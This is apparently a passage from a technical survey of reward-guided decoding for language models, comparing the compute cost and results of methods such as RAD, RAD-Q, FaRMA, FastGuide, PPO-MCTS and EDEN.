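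SyRuP's advantage was clearest when a user's instructions contradicted the system prompt over several turns. In that part of IHEval, a test of which instructions take priority, Qwen2.5 1.5B followed the system prompt's rules in 6.5% of cases without guidance, 9.6% with GenARM and still only 25.0% with SyRuP. Kim and colleagues warn that a model that follows system prompts more closely would do so equally when those prompts are hidden or undesirable.

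Most of SyRuP's improvement comes from the system prompt's shift, the term that isn't trained. On Multifaceted-Bench with the Qwen model, this shift alone raised the score from 3.25 to 3.68, while the learned reward alone raised it to 3.43. Using both raised it to 3.95, compared with GenARM's 3.74. About one in ten of the tokens SyRuP chose was not the top choice of the base model or either added term.

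## Scoring every candidate in one pass

RAD, ARGS and PARGS run the expert separately for each candidate token. With a shortlist of 20 candidates, the expert runs 20 times for every token the base model generates. The experts in DExperts and GenARM are language models, which score the whole vocabulary in a single pass. Researchers have since redesigned reward models to work the same way, and have looked for steps where the decoder doesn't need a new score.

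### Caching

Suppose the expert scores k candidates at each of m steps and rereads the response from the start for each candidate. It reads one token per candidate at the first step, two at the second and m at the last, for a total of km(m + 1)/2 tokens, which is O(km²). With 20 candidates and a 500-token response, the total is about 2.5 million tokens, not counting the prompt.

Deng and Raffel avoid this rereading by using a left-to-right expert in RAD and caching its vectors. In a left-to-right model, the vectors for each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the cached vectors stay valid when a new token is added. The expert processes only one new token per candidate, which reduces the total to O(km), or 10,000 tokens in the example. A bidirectional model can't reuse its vectors this way because each one depends on the whole text, so the expert has to recompute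 all of them for every new candidate.

### Counting operations

Deng and Raffel estimated the remaining computation by counting arithmetic operations. A transformer uses about two operations per parameter to process one token, not counting the parameters that store its vocabulary. Scoring with GPT-2 Small therefore takes 0.17 billion operations per candidate, or 3.4 billion for 20 candidates. GPT-2 Large uses 1.42 billion operations to generate each token, so guidance raises the total to 4.8 billion, 3.4 times as many. LLaMA 65B uses 129 billion per token, so the same 3.4 billion adds only 3%.

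| Method | Total cost on GPT-2 Large | Total cost on LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided, or trained in advance | 1× | 1× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD, k = 20 | 3.4× | 1.03× |
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |

PPLM increases computation by the same factor at both sizes because its extra forward and backward passes go through the base model. The other methods add relatively little computation to the large model only because their experts stay small. Keeping the expert small conflicts with Deng and Raffel's advice to take it from the base model's family so that the two share a tokenizer. The smallest LLaMA model has 7 billion parameters and needs 12.9 billion operations per token. Scoring 20 candidates with it would take 258 billion operations, and guidance would triple the computation needed to run LLaMA 65B.

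Rashid and colleagues used the same formula for PARGS with ten candidates, but they counted only the extra compute. Guidance adds 4.3 times the base model's compute on GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times on Llama-2-7B. Best-of-10 adds 9 times the base model's compute on any base model, because it writes nine more responses.

These figures for PARGS are probably far too low. The formula counts one new token per candidate for the expert, but the expert in these tests, DeBERTa-v3-large, is bidirectional and must reprocess the whole text for each candidate. If the text so far has 100 tokens, scoring ten candidates means processing 1,000 tokens at each step instead of 10. The extra computation on Llama-2-7B would then be about 47 times the base computation, and best-of-10 would need less computation than PARGS.

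### Delay and memory

Even a correct operation count can understate how long a user waits. The expert can't start until the base model has produced its shortlist, and the base model can't start the next token until the expert has finished, so each token takes the sum of their running times. When generating one token at a time, a GPU also spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. GPT-2 Small has about 1/500 as many parameters as LLaMA 65B, but its 12 layers still have to run after the larger model's 80.

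Rashid and colleagues later tested ARGS with a base model and an expert of the same size and a shortlist of ten tokens. It took about 16 times as long as unguided decoding, compared with the 11 times expected from the operation count.

Memory use also grows with k. Deng and Raffel warn that tracking and copying the cache uses GPU memory and reduces the number of tokens generated per second. For GPT-2 Small, the cache holds about 18,000 numbers per token of text. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token prefix takes 37 megabytes, and a separate copy for each of 20 candidates takes about 740 megabytes, three times the size of the expert's weights. Software that lets the candidates share one copy of the prefix's cache would avoid most of this memory use.

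### Two ways to build the expert

RAD's expert takes the candidate as part of its input, so each pass returns one number. An expert can instead read only the prefix and return a number for every token in the vocabulary, as a language model does with its logits. Troshin and colleagues call these designs V-style and Q-style, after the reinforcement learning functions that give the value of a situation (V) and the value of each action available in it (Q).

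At each step, RAD needs k passes of its expert, DExperts needs two (one for each of its models), and a Q-style reward model needs one. Troshin and colleagues also list one pass for GeDi, but GeDi runs its network under two labels, so Deng and Raffel's count of two is more accurate.

An expert can need even less compute if it reuses the base model's work. In SyRuP, the method for following system prompts, Kim and colleagues compute one vector per step from the base model's internal representations and derive every plausible candidate's reward from it. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies a similar idea to recommender systems that generate a recommended item's code one symbol at a time. A small scoring network attached to the generator computes rewards from its hidden vectors, and these rewards guide a beam search. But an expert built this way needs access to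 the base model's internals and works with only that model.

### RAD-Q

Troshin and colleagues rebuilt RAD's expert in the Q style and called the result RAD-Q. It keeps a separate small model, such as GPT-2 Small, which reads the prefix $s$ and summarises it in a vector $h(s)$ of 768 numbers. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $e(v)$ of the same length. The reward is

$$\hat r(v \mid s) = \underbrace{h(s)\cdot w}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{h(s)\cdot W e(v)}_{\text{change due to } v}$$

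where training sets the vector $w$ and the matrix $W$. The baseline estimates the reward of the prefix, and the second term estimates how much the candidate will raise or lower it. After training, $We(v)$ is fixed for every token, so a program can compute it once and store it. Scoring a candidate then takes 768 multiplications instead of a pass through 12 layers. By Deng and Raffel's formula, the total cost on GPT-2 Large would fall from 3.4 times the unguided cost to about 1.12 times.

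The baseline is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax and does not directly affect which token is chosen. It is used in training, where it accounts for the part of the reward that comes from the prefix, so that the second term represents only the candidate's contribution.

Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-Q in two ways. The first uses the human labels and RAD's original loss, which weights longer prefixes more heavily. The second is distillation, in which RAD-Q learns to reproduce the scores of RAD's existing expert. The expert scores a prefix together with its next token, and training minimises the squared difference between that score and RAD-Q's score for the same token.

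In the training data for both versions, a prefix usually has only one or a few next tokens, so the data contain nothing about the other 50,000. RAD-Q therefore adds a regularisation term that penalises the square of the change term for one random vocabulary token at each position. This pushes the scores of unrelated tokens towards the baseline. If all candidates score the baseline, guidance leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, so the expert need not affect the output when it has learned nothing relevant.

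In the detoxification test, the distilled RAD-Q closely matched RAD's trade-off between toxicity and perplexity, with GPT-2 Large and with Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the sentiment test, it did slightly better than the RAD expert it was distilled from. The version trained on labels was a little worse in both tests. Troshin and colleagues suspect that distillation helps because the same short prefix appears in the data with many different labels, which a model trained on them has to average, while RAD's expert supplies a single score. Removing the regularisation, or both the regularisation and the baseline, made the text slightly less fluent but hardly changed its toxicity.

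### The rank bottleneck

RAD-Q gives up some flexibility for speed. The ideal rewards can be arranged in a table with one row for each prefix and one column for each token. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all its rows. If a token's reward never depended on the prefix, every row would be the same and the rank would be 1. The more a token's reward depends on the prefix, the higher the rank can be.

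RAD-Q computes each row of its table as a weighted sum of 768 basic rows, using the numbers in $h(s)$ as the weights. The table's rank therefore can't exceed 768, however good the network that computes $h(s)$ is. RAD has no such limit because each candidate passes through all the layers together with the prefix. Language models have the same limit as RAD-Q in their output layer, where researchers call it the softmax bottleneck.

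Troshin and colleagues give an example that needs a high rank. Suppose a model may mention some people by name but not others. The prefix ends with a first name, and the candidates are last names. In the matrix, a 1 marks an allowed person, a 0 marks a blocked one, and a question mark means the combination isn't in the data.

| Prefix ends with | Adams | Brown | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | ? | ? |
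| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank is at least 3 whatever numbers replace the question marks. Only Anna's row has a 1 under Adams, so no mixture of the other two rows can produce it. Ben's row differs from Carla's in the same way under Brown. With 1,024 first names and 1,024 last names in this pattern, the rank is 1,024, which is more than RAD-Q can represent with 768 numbers. Neither "Ben" nor "Adams" is a problem alone, so the expert's score has to depend on the exact pair.

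They tested this case with experts built from GPT-2 Small. RAD's design fitted the table with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001. Only about one known entry in 500 is a 1, so if an error of 0.0001 falls mainly on those entries, it is enough for the expert to score about 50 of the 1,024 allowed people as blocked. Spread evenly, the same error would correspond to only about 0.01 per entry.

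The toxicity and sentiment data did not require a high rank. When Troshin and colleagues computed RAD's scores for every possible next token after randomly chosen training prefixes, the rank of the resulting table tended to stay below 768. RAD's expert was therefore not using the extra flexibility that its k passes make possible.

They also looked for the lowest rank that could fit the labels. Most of the table is empty, and a prefix that occurs only once has a single known entry. Filling its whole row with that number fits the data perfectly. Rows filled this way are all multiples of the same row, so together they add at most one to the rank. For the remaining prefixes, they used an algorithm that fills in the missing entries while keeping the rank low. The table below gives the mean squared error at each rank, where rank 0 means predicting zero everywhere.

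| Rank | Toxicity data | Sentiment data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

Even at rank 255, the typical error is below 0.02 for both datasets. This makes sense for toxicity, because a slur is offensive after almost any prefix.

However, the rank is low partly because the data reveal so little of the table. The true rewards for the missing entries could follow a more complicated pattern that neither expert would have learned from these labels. Troshin and colleagues say that some kinds of toxicity may need a high rank and that this requires further study. They also note that Value Augmented Sampling found V-style experts better than Q-style ones in its own comparison. GenARM's proof that its expert can match any ordinary reward model assumes a network of unlimited flexibility, so it doesn't account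 for the bottleneck. A one-pass expert is therefore a reasonable default for broad properties such as tone, but riskier for rules about exact combinations of words.

### FaRMA

RAD-Q makes an existing kind of score cheaper to compute. Rashid and colleagues also used the one-pass design to train a different kind of score. Their system, FaRMA, values a prefix by the best response that could follow it. Calculating this directly would mean searching every possible continuation, so they use a condition that links each prefix to the prefixes one token longer:

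$$V(s) = \max_v V(s,v)$$

The value of a prefix must equal the value of its best one-token extension. The same condition applies to that extension, and so on to the end of the response, where the value is the ordinary reward. If the condition holds everywhere, each prefix's value is the reward of its best possible completion, and no search is necessary.

FaRMA's expert has the architecture of a language model, but its outputs are rewards for the possible next tokens. Training alternates between two losses:

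1. The Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of complete responses teaches the expert which finished texts people prefer.
2. The loss $\frac{1}{2}\big[V(s) - \max_v V(s,v)\big]^2$ on unfinished texts teaches it to satisfy the condition. The unfinished texts come from the preferred responses, and this stage uses no preference labels.

Suppose the expert scores an unfinished summary at 1.0, but the best next token would raise the score to 2.0. The second loss is then 0.5, and training moves the prefix's score towards 2.0. For summarisation, Rashid and colleagues alternated five times, using 8,000 examples in each stage.

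The second loss is practical only with an expert that scores every candidate in one pass, because finding the maximum requires a score for every token in the vocabulary. The base model for summarisation, Llama 3.2 1B, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An expert that reads one candidate at a time would therefore need about 128,000 passes for a single training prefix, while FaRMA's expert needs one.

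Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough expert, a prefix of the best response never scores below any other prefix. Neither assumption holds in practice. The rank bottleneck limits FaRMA's expert too, and the maximum causes overestimation, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. This problem is well known from Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method that FaRMA resembles. If 128,000 tokens had the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score would on average be more than 0.4 too high. The excess cancels during decoding only if it is the same for every candidate. RAD-Q's regularisation restrains the scores of tokens missing from the data, but FaRMA's two losses contain no such term.

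The next table shows the saving at decoding time, measured as the average number of model calls per response when the methods summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. CD is Controlled Decoding. CARDS samples one segment of text at a time and scores it before continuing.

| Method | Base model calls | Expert calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 107 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 338 |
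| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 642 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 657 |
| CD | 60 | 603 | 663 |

FaRMA makes two calls per token, while PARGS, ARGS and CD make 11, one to the base model and ten to the expert. CARDS calls the expert least often, but it discards many of the segments it samples, so it calls the base model almost six times as often as FaRMA. On the HH-RLHF conversations, FaRMA made 180 calls in total, CARDS made 438 and PARGS made 845. FaRMA's advantage over PARGS was smaller there because FaRMA's replies were longer.

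Average generation time on TL;DR fell from 19.4 seconds with the usual design to 2.99 seconds with FaRMA. Rashid and colleagues also tried an expert half the size of the base model on the HH-RLHF conversations. It reduced computation further and still improved on unguided text, though by less than the full-size expert.

### Guiding fewer steps

Even a one-pass expert has to run at every token, but many tokens hardly need guidance. After "as a matter of", the base model is almost certain to write "fact", and a modest reward won't change that. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* therefore applies the expert only where the base model's probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over several tokens. The paper also tested choosing steps by their position in the text, because earlier research had found that the first tokens strongly shape a response. This was only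 partly effective, and entropy was the most reliable signal across the aims tested.

Another option is to compute guidance once and use it for several tokens. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) does this for diffusion language models such as LLaDA. These models start with a row of blanks, predict a distribution for every blank at once, and fill the blanks in over many steps, often starting with those whose predictions are most certain.

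Guidance for these models can use gradients. The decoder provisionally completes the text, a reward model scores it, and the gradient shows how to change the logits at each blank to raise the score. Sampling tokens for the provisional completion breaks the gradient. A weighted average of all the tokens' vectors preserves it, but may not resemble any real token when the language model is unsure. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* mixes the two according to the language model's uncertainty at each blank. This guidance works well but is slow, because a decoder that fills in one token at a time typically runs three forward and backward passes through the reward model for each token.

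Filling in several blanks per step would be faster, but each new token changes both the base model's logits and the guidance. Thaker and colleagues tested which of the two a decoder can safely reuse within a group of tokens, and found that reusing the guidance did little harm. The decoder first fills the positions where the model is already confident, and slightly outdated guidance barely changes the distribution there.

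Reusing the base model's logits made the text clearly worse, because tokens chosen separately may not fit together. Guidance aggravates this problem. Thaker and colleagues checked 64 points as each response was generated and counted conflicts, where filling in one token cut the probability of the other proposed token by a factor of 2.7 or more. The average rose from 1.04 conflicts per prompt without guidance to 2.47 with it. In one example, a guided decoder that filled in several tokens at once made an arithmetic error and gave the length of a line as 6 instead of 10.

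FastGuide therefore computes the guidance once for up to eight positions but updates the base model's logits after each token:

1. The decoder runs the full base model and computes the guidance once, then picks the eight blanks with the most confident predictions.
2. It fills in the first of them.
3. For each of the others, it updates the logits with a partial pass that recomputes only a few positions around the latest token and the next blank. It then adds the stored guidance.
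4. If the most likely token now has a probability of at least 0.5, the decoder fills in the blank. Otherwise it leaves the blank for a later step.

On three benchmarks with two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as guiding one token at a time, and its reward scores were at most 0.75 points lower. The table shows the results on RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each method generated four responses per prompt, and the reward shown is for the best of the four. A separate language model also rated quality from 1 to 5.

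| Method | Dream: seconds per response | Reward | Judge | LLaDA: seconds per response | Reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, best of 4 | 6.3 | 4.41 | 4.06 | 6.6 | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Guided one token at a time | 22.9 | 5.42 | 4.15 | 24.9 | 5.25 | 4.02 |
| FastGuide | 6.2 | 4.70 | 4.04 | 6.5 | 4.53 | 3.92 |

FastGuide takes about as long as best-of-4 and gets a higher reward, but that reward comes from the same model that guided the text. Across the three benchmarks and two models, the separate judge rated the slower guidance above best-of-4 in all six comparisons, but rated FastGuide above best-of-4 in only two, with one tie. The differences are small, but by this measure the faster method loses most of the gain from guidance.

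## Looking ahead: rollouts and tree search

An expert that scores only a prefix has to predict how the text will end. A decoder can check that prediction by having the base model continue the text from each candidate token and scoring the result. Each trial continuation is called a rollout, and choosing tokens this way is called lookahead. Lookahead takes far more computation than scoring the candidates directly, which is why much of the research is about using less of it.

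*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with CommonGen, a task in which a model must write a sensible sentence containing certain words. In one example, the sentence still needs the word "snow". "Summer" is the more probable next word, but "winter" makes it much easier to include "snow" later. A check of the text so far can't distinguish between them, because neither word is "snow".

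A left-to-right decoder also can't go back and fix a bad choice. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) describes the dead ends that can result, where every available continuation scores badly. Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022), in *PPL-MCTS*, add that a classifier's scores become more meaningful as the text grows, so a decoder that relies on early scores may make a mistake and then build on it. Rollouts that run to the end avoid this weakness because the expert scores complete texts, as an ordinary reward model is trained to do.

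### The procedure and its cost

The basic version repeats four steps for every token:

1. The base model proposes k candidate tokens.
2. Starting from each candidate, the base model writes a rollout of up to L tokens.
3. The expert scores each resulting text.
4. The decoder picks a candidate by its score, usually combined with the base model's probability, and discards the rollouts.

Suppose there are ten candidates at each step, the text is 50 tokens long and every rollout runs to the end. At the first step, 49 tokens remain after each candidate, so the rollouts generate 490 tokens. At the second step they generate 480, and at the last step none. The total is 10 × (49 + 48 + … + 0) = 12,250 extra tokens, or 245 times the length of the text. With k candidates and a text of m tokens, the total is km(m − 1)/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of extra tokens.

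Running the ten rollouts in parallel saves time, but the decoder still generates each rollout one token at a time. It must run 1,225 extra steps in sequence, and the expert must score 500 texts.

Shorter rollouts are one way to save computation. Another is to search only at some steps, as in the lookahead algorithm of *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), which generates images from tokens. It branches at every s-th token and samples a single token at the steps in between. The savings multiply when a decoder does both:

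| Rollout length | Lookahead at | Extra tokens | Multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end | Every token | 12,250 | 245 |
| 5 tokens | Every token | 2,350 | 47 |
| To the end | Every fifth token | 2,250 | 45 |
| 5 tokens | Every fifth token | 450 | 9 |

After a short rollout, the expert still has to score unfinished text, although the text is now five tokens longer. A value model, trained to predict the final reward from a prefix, can score the text at the end of a short rollout or replace the rollout.

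A learned value can also be less noisy than a sampled rollout. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) states that scores from sampled rollouts are likely to have high variance. Suppose texts that continue from token A succeed 60% of the time and those that continue from token B succeed 40%. With one rollout from each and a coin toss to settle ties, the decoder picks A only 60% of the time. With ten rollouts from each, it picks A 81% of the time but uses ten times as much compute.

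### NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding

Lu and colleagues borrowed their scoring rule from A\* search, a route-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost remaining. For text, the rule is

$$f(s,v) = \log P(s,v) + \lambda\, h(s,v)$$

where $P(s,v)$ is the base model's probability for the prefix plus the candidate, and $h$ is an estimate of what comes next. When a required word is missing, $h$ is the logarithm of the highest probability that the base model gives that word at any position in the rollout. The rollout doesn't have to contain the word, so even a single greedy rollout gives a graded score.

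This version of the example uses made-up numbers. "Summer" has a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2. In the rollouts, the probability of "snow" peaks at 0.01 after "summer" and at 0.30 after "winter". With λ = 1, the scores are −5.5 for "summer" and −2.8 for "winter", leaving out the part they share. "Winter" scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.2.

The base model's own probabilities supply the estimate and a program tracks the required words, so the method uses no separate expert model. But the experiments isolate the effect of lookahead well, because the comparison method, NeuroLogic, is the same beam search without it. Crowdworkers rated 100 outputs per task on a three-point scale. The last row compares ordinary beam search with and without lookahead on stories with no required words. In that row, $h$ is the log-probability of the rollout.

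| Task and base model | Overall rating, no lookahead | Overall rating, greedy lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| CommonGen, GPT-2 as released | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| Questions from keywords, GPT-2 as released | 2.51 | 2.76 |
| Stories, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 2.32 | 2.57 |

Lookahead helped most where the base model had no training for the task and the constraints were hard to meet together. In the question task, where the output had to include all the keywords and be a grammatical question, lookahead raised keyword coverage from 90.6% to 100%. In English-to-German translation with required terms, NeuroLogic already used 95.1% of the terms, and lookahead raised this only to 95.8%.

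On CommonGen, quality improved as the rollouts grew to about five to seven tokens, then declined as they grew longer. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of predicting text that far ahead. A long greedy rollout is a single continuation that the finished sentence may not follow, so its later tokens are weak evidence about the candidate.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Plain lookahead uses as much computation on unpromising candidates as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, uses more of it on the candidates that look more promising. For text, the root of the tree is the prefix, and each branch adds a token.

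PPL-MCTS uses it with a classifier that estimates whether a text has a desired property, such as a positive tone. Before choosing each token, the decoder runs a fixed number of simulations, each with four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, the decoder follows the branch with the highest selection score until it reaches a text that it hasn't yet extended.
2. Expand: the base model computes the next-token probabilities for that text, and the decoder adds the possible next tokens as branches.
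3. Evaluate: the decoder samples one of the new branches, the base model writes from there to the end, and the classifier scores the finished text.
4. Back up: the decoder adds this score to the running total of every branch on the path back to the root and increases their visit counts by one.

The selection score of branch $i$ is

$$\frac{s_i}{n_i} + c\,P(i)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the total score from its simulations, $n_i$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $P(i)$ is the base model's probability for the token. The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second favours tokens that the base model finds likely and that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two.

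In this made-up case, $c$ is 1 and the parent has had 16 visits:

| Token | Base probability | Visits | Average score | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| person | 0.1 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| more | 0.3 | 0 | none, counted as 0 | 1.20 |

The search tries "more" next because it is fairly likely and still untested. If the resulting text scores 0.1, the selection score of "more" drops to 0.72, and the next simulation goes back to "person". After the last simulation, PPL-MCTS writes the token with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average score, which might come from one lucky rollout.

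The averages in the tree differ from those of independently sampled rollouts. In the earlier example, prefix A has endings worth 6 or −6 with equal probability, so independent rollouts average 0. Tree search returns mostly to the good ending once it has found it, so the average rises towards 6.

Chaffin and colleagues tested PPL-MCTS on English and French product reviews and on tweets labelled with emotions. They measured success with a second classifier, trained on different data from the one that guided the search, so their results are less circular than many in this field. PPL-MCTS matched or beat the best earlier methods without changing the base model's weights. Generating several varied drafts and choosing among them with the guiding classifier was also competitive, and it took much less computation. The search tended to produce repetitive text, as greedy decoding does, so the decoder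 lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

### PPO-MCTS: reusing the value model

PPO training produces a language model and a value model, which reads an unfinished text and predicts the reward the language model will receive from that point on, less the KL penalties. Developers usually discard the value model when training ends. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses it as the expert in a tree search, with the PPO-trained language model as the base model. The value model suits this role because it was trained on unfinished texts written by the language model it now guides.

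PPO-MCTS keeps the four steps of tree search but changes several details:

- The value model scores the selected text directly, so there are no rollouts.
- Each branch's score includes the KL penalty for its token, so the search also counts the cost of drifting from the model that PPO started with.
- An untried branch starts with the value of its parent instead of zero. The values can be in the tens, so a branch starting at zero might never get a visit, and the search would behave like greedy decoding.
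- The decoder samples the next token according to the visit counts, which gives more varied text than always taking the most visited one.

The first experiment steered a PPO-trained GPT-2 Large towards a sentiment opposite to the prompt's. For the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the aim was a positive ending. The PPO model's most likely next word, "bad", led to a negative text, while the search chose "person" and reached a positive one.

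With 50 simulations per token, the share of positive continuations after negative prompts rose from 52.4% to 86.7%. Steering in the opposite direction raised the share of negative continuations from 65.3% to 91.1%. Perplexity fell slightly in both cases. In a separate test, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.124.

The human ratings were less favourable. Annotators preferred the search's sentiment more often, by 49% to 27% for positive text and 47% to 29% for negative text, with the rest ties. But they preferred its relevance to the prompt less often, by 37% to 44% for positive text and 30% to 50% for negative text, and they found it less fluent when the target was negative. Liu, Cohen and colleagues say the method maintains fluency and topicality, but their ratings only partly support this.

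The table compares the alternatives they tried when steering towards positive text.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO model, ordinary sampling | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-N, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model, one token ahead, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
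| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with 5 times the training | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO with 10 times the training | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO with 5 times the training, plus tree search | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The one-token method is a poor proxy for the guided decoding in RAD or Value Augmented Sampling. It samples from the value scores alone and uses the base model only to supply ten candidates, which probably explains the high perplexity. The tree search also had more candidates in this comparison, 50 instead of ten. With ten candidates and ten simulations, it reached between 63% and 84%, depending on the temperature settings, so part of its advantage comes from the larger budget.

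Liu, Cohen and colleagues conclude that search is better than longer PPO training. But with ten times the original training, the PPO model nearly matches search on sentiment, though with higher perplexity, and needs no extra computation at decoding time. The stronger argument for search is that it still adds about 20 percentage points to the model with five times the training.

More simulations increased control, with diminishing returns. In this test the number of candidates grew along with the number of simulations:

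| Simulations and candidates per token | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 2.60 |
| 10 | 79.0% | 2.85 |
| 20 | 82.9% | 3.08 |
| 50 | 86.7% | 3.42 |

Each simulation runs the language model and the value model once. If the two models are the same size, S simulations multiply the compute needed for decoding by about 2S, or 100 with 50 simulations. The decoder can avoid some of this computation by keeping the part of the tree below the chosen token. Going from 10 simulations to 50 still takes about five times as much compute and gains less than 8 points.

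The gains were small on the other tasks. When a model wrote background facts to help a second model answer common-sense questions, search raised the second model's accuracy from 58.7% to 59.1%. Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe this as a 12% increase in usefulness, relative to the 3.6 points that facts from ordinary sampling had added.

### Streaming Looking Ahead

A separate expert slows a search down because the two models have to keep passing text back and forth. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) builds the expert into the language model instead. It adds a narrow second channel to every layer, which reads the layer's usual output and passes along an estimate of the final reward. The model produces next-token probabilities and a score for the text so far in the same pass. The channel adds about 36 million parameters to the model's 8 billion,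 and the original weights can stay frozen.

The search is simpler than MCTS. From the current text, the model writes two different ten-token continuations, then extends each of them in two ways. Each of the first two continuations gets the higher score of its two extensions. The decoder keeps whichever of the first two has the better score and repeats the search from its end, reusing the extensions already written there. After the first round, the model writes about four new continuations for each one the decoder keeps.

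Zhang and colleagues estimate that the delay grows with the depth of the tree, not the number of branches, because the branches can run in parallel. A tree with 64 end points and four branches at each split would take about three times as long as greedy decoding. The server still has to compute every branch, so a busy one would save much less time than this suggests.

They trained the new channel on pairs of responses, applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the average of the scores at all positions. As with the ordinary reward models that Rashid and colleagues analysed, this loss doesn't determine the scores of unfinished text, which the search relies on.

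With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model, the search won 79.7% of comparisons with greedy decoding, averaged over three sets of general instructions and counting a tie as half a win. DPO training on the same data, with greedy decoding, did slightly better at 82.6%, and combining DPO with the search reached 89.4%. The search still helped after training, beating greedy decoding in 74.3% of comparisons when both used the DPO model.

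These win rates probably overstate the improvement a person would notice. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the outputs, so every method trained on those pairs was learning the judge's preferences. Zhang and colleagues also compared their search only with methods fast enough for live text, such as sampling and beam search, and not with best-of-4, which would generate about as many tokens as their search.

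Searching deeper improved the results, but adding more branches at each split could make them worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned reward. A deeper search scores the text after more of it has been generated. Each extra branch adds a text that the expert might mis-score, and the decoder picks the highest-scoring text even when its score is wrong.

### Branching only where the model is unsure

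*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) varies the number of branches from token to token. Its method, EDEN, divides the entropy of the next-token distribution by the highest value possible for that vocabulary, multiplies the result by a maximum number of branches (five in the main tests), and rounds to a whole number, with a minimum of one. With a maximum of five, a distribution at 60% of the highest possible entropy gets three branches, and a nearly certain one gets a single branch, as in greedy decoding. EDEN ranks the partial texts by their log-probability and drops those that can no longer beat the best one found.

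The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and no reward model. An expansion here is one branch explored.

| Test | Greedy, correct | Beam search, correct | EDEN, correct | Beam search, expansions | EDEN, expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 1,200 | 598 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 27.4% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 1,200 | 840 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 1,200 | 965 |
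| SciBench (university science) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,200 | 1,018 |

EDEN and beam search differ in accuracy by no more than the margins of error, which are 4 points on MATH-500 and about 7 on HumanEval. EDEN's reduction in expansions is clearer, ranging from 15% to 50%. Evans and colleagues caution that uneven branching is harder to run in parallel on a GPU, so the time saved may be smaller.

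EDEN can also guide its search with a reward. In one test, Evans and colleagues added a bonus from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores the steps of a mathematical solution. Accuracy rose from 32% to 36%, but the test had only 50 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers, which is little evidence of how well the combination works.

*DeepLook* (2026) combines branching at uncertain points with short rollouts, and picks the branch in which the model's own predictions are most confident. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it reached 86.7% accuracy with 12.7 million tokens. A majority vote over 512 complete solutions reached 82.3% with 401 million, about 30 times as many tokens for a score lower by little more than one problem. Scoring the rollouts used less than a quarter of *DeepLook*'s tokens.

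### Rewards before or after beams merge

Beam search requires deciding when to apply the expert. At each step, the decoder extends several partial texts, merges the extensions into one pool and keeps the best. If it ranks the pool by probability alone, it may discard a valuable but unlikely extension before the expert scores it.

*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* compares the possibilities in its recommender system, which writes a short code for each item. The items are live streams on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and the reward estimates how users will respond, such as whether they will click.

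- Before the merge, the expert scores the likeliest extensions of every partial code. With 10 partial codes and 50 extensions of each, that takes 500 scores per symbol.
- After the merge, the expert scores only a pool that has already passed a cut by probability. A pool of 30 takes 30 scores, but the reward can't bring back anything that missed the cut.
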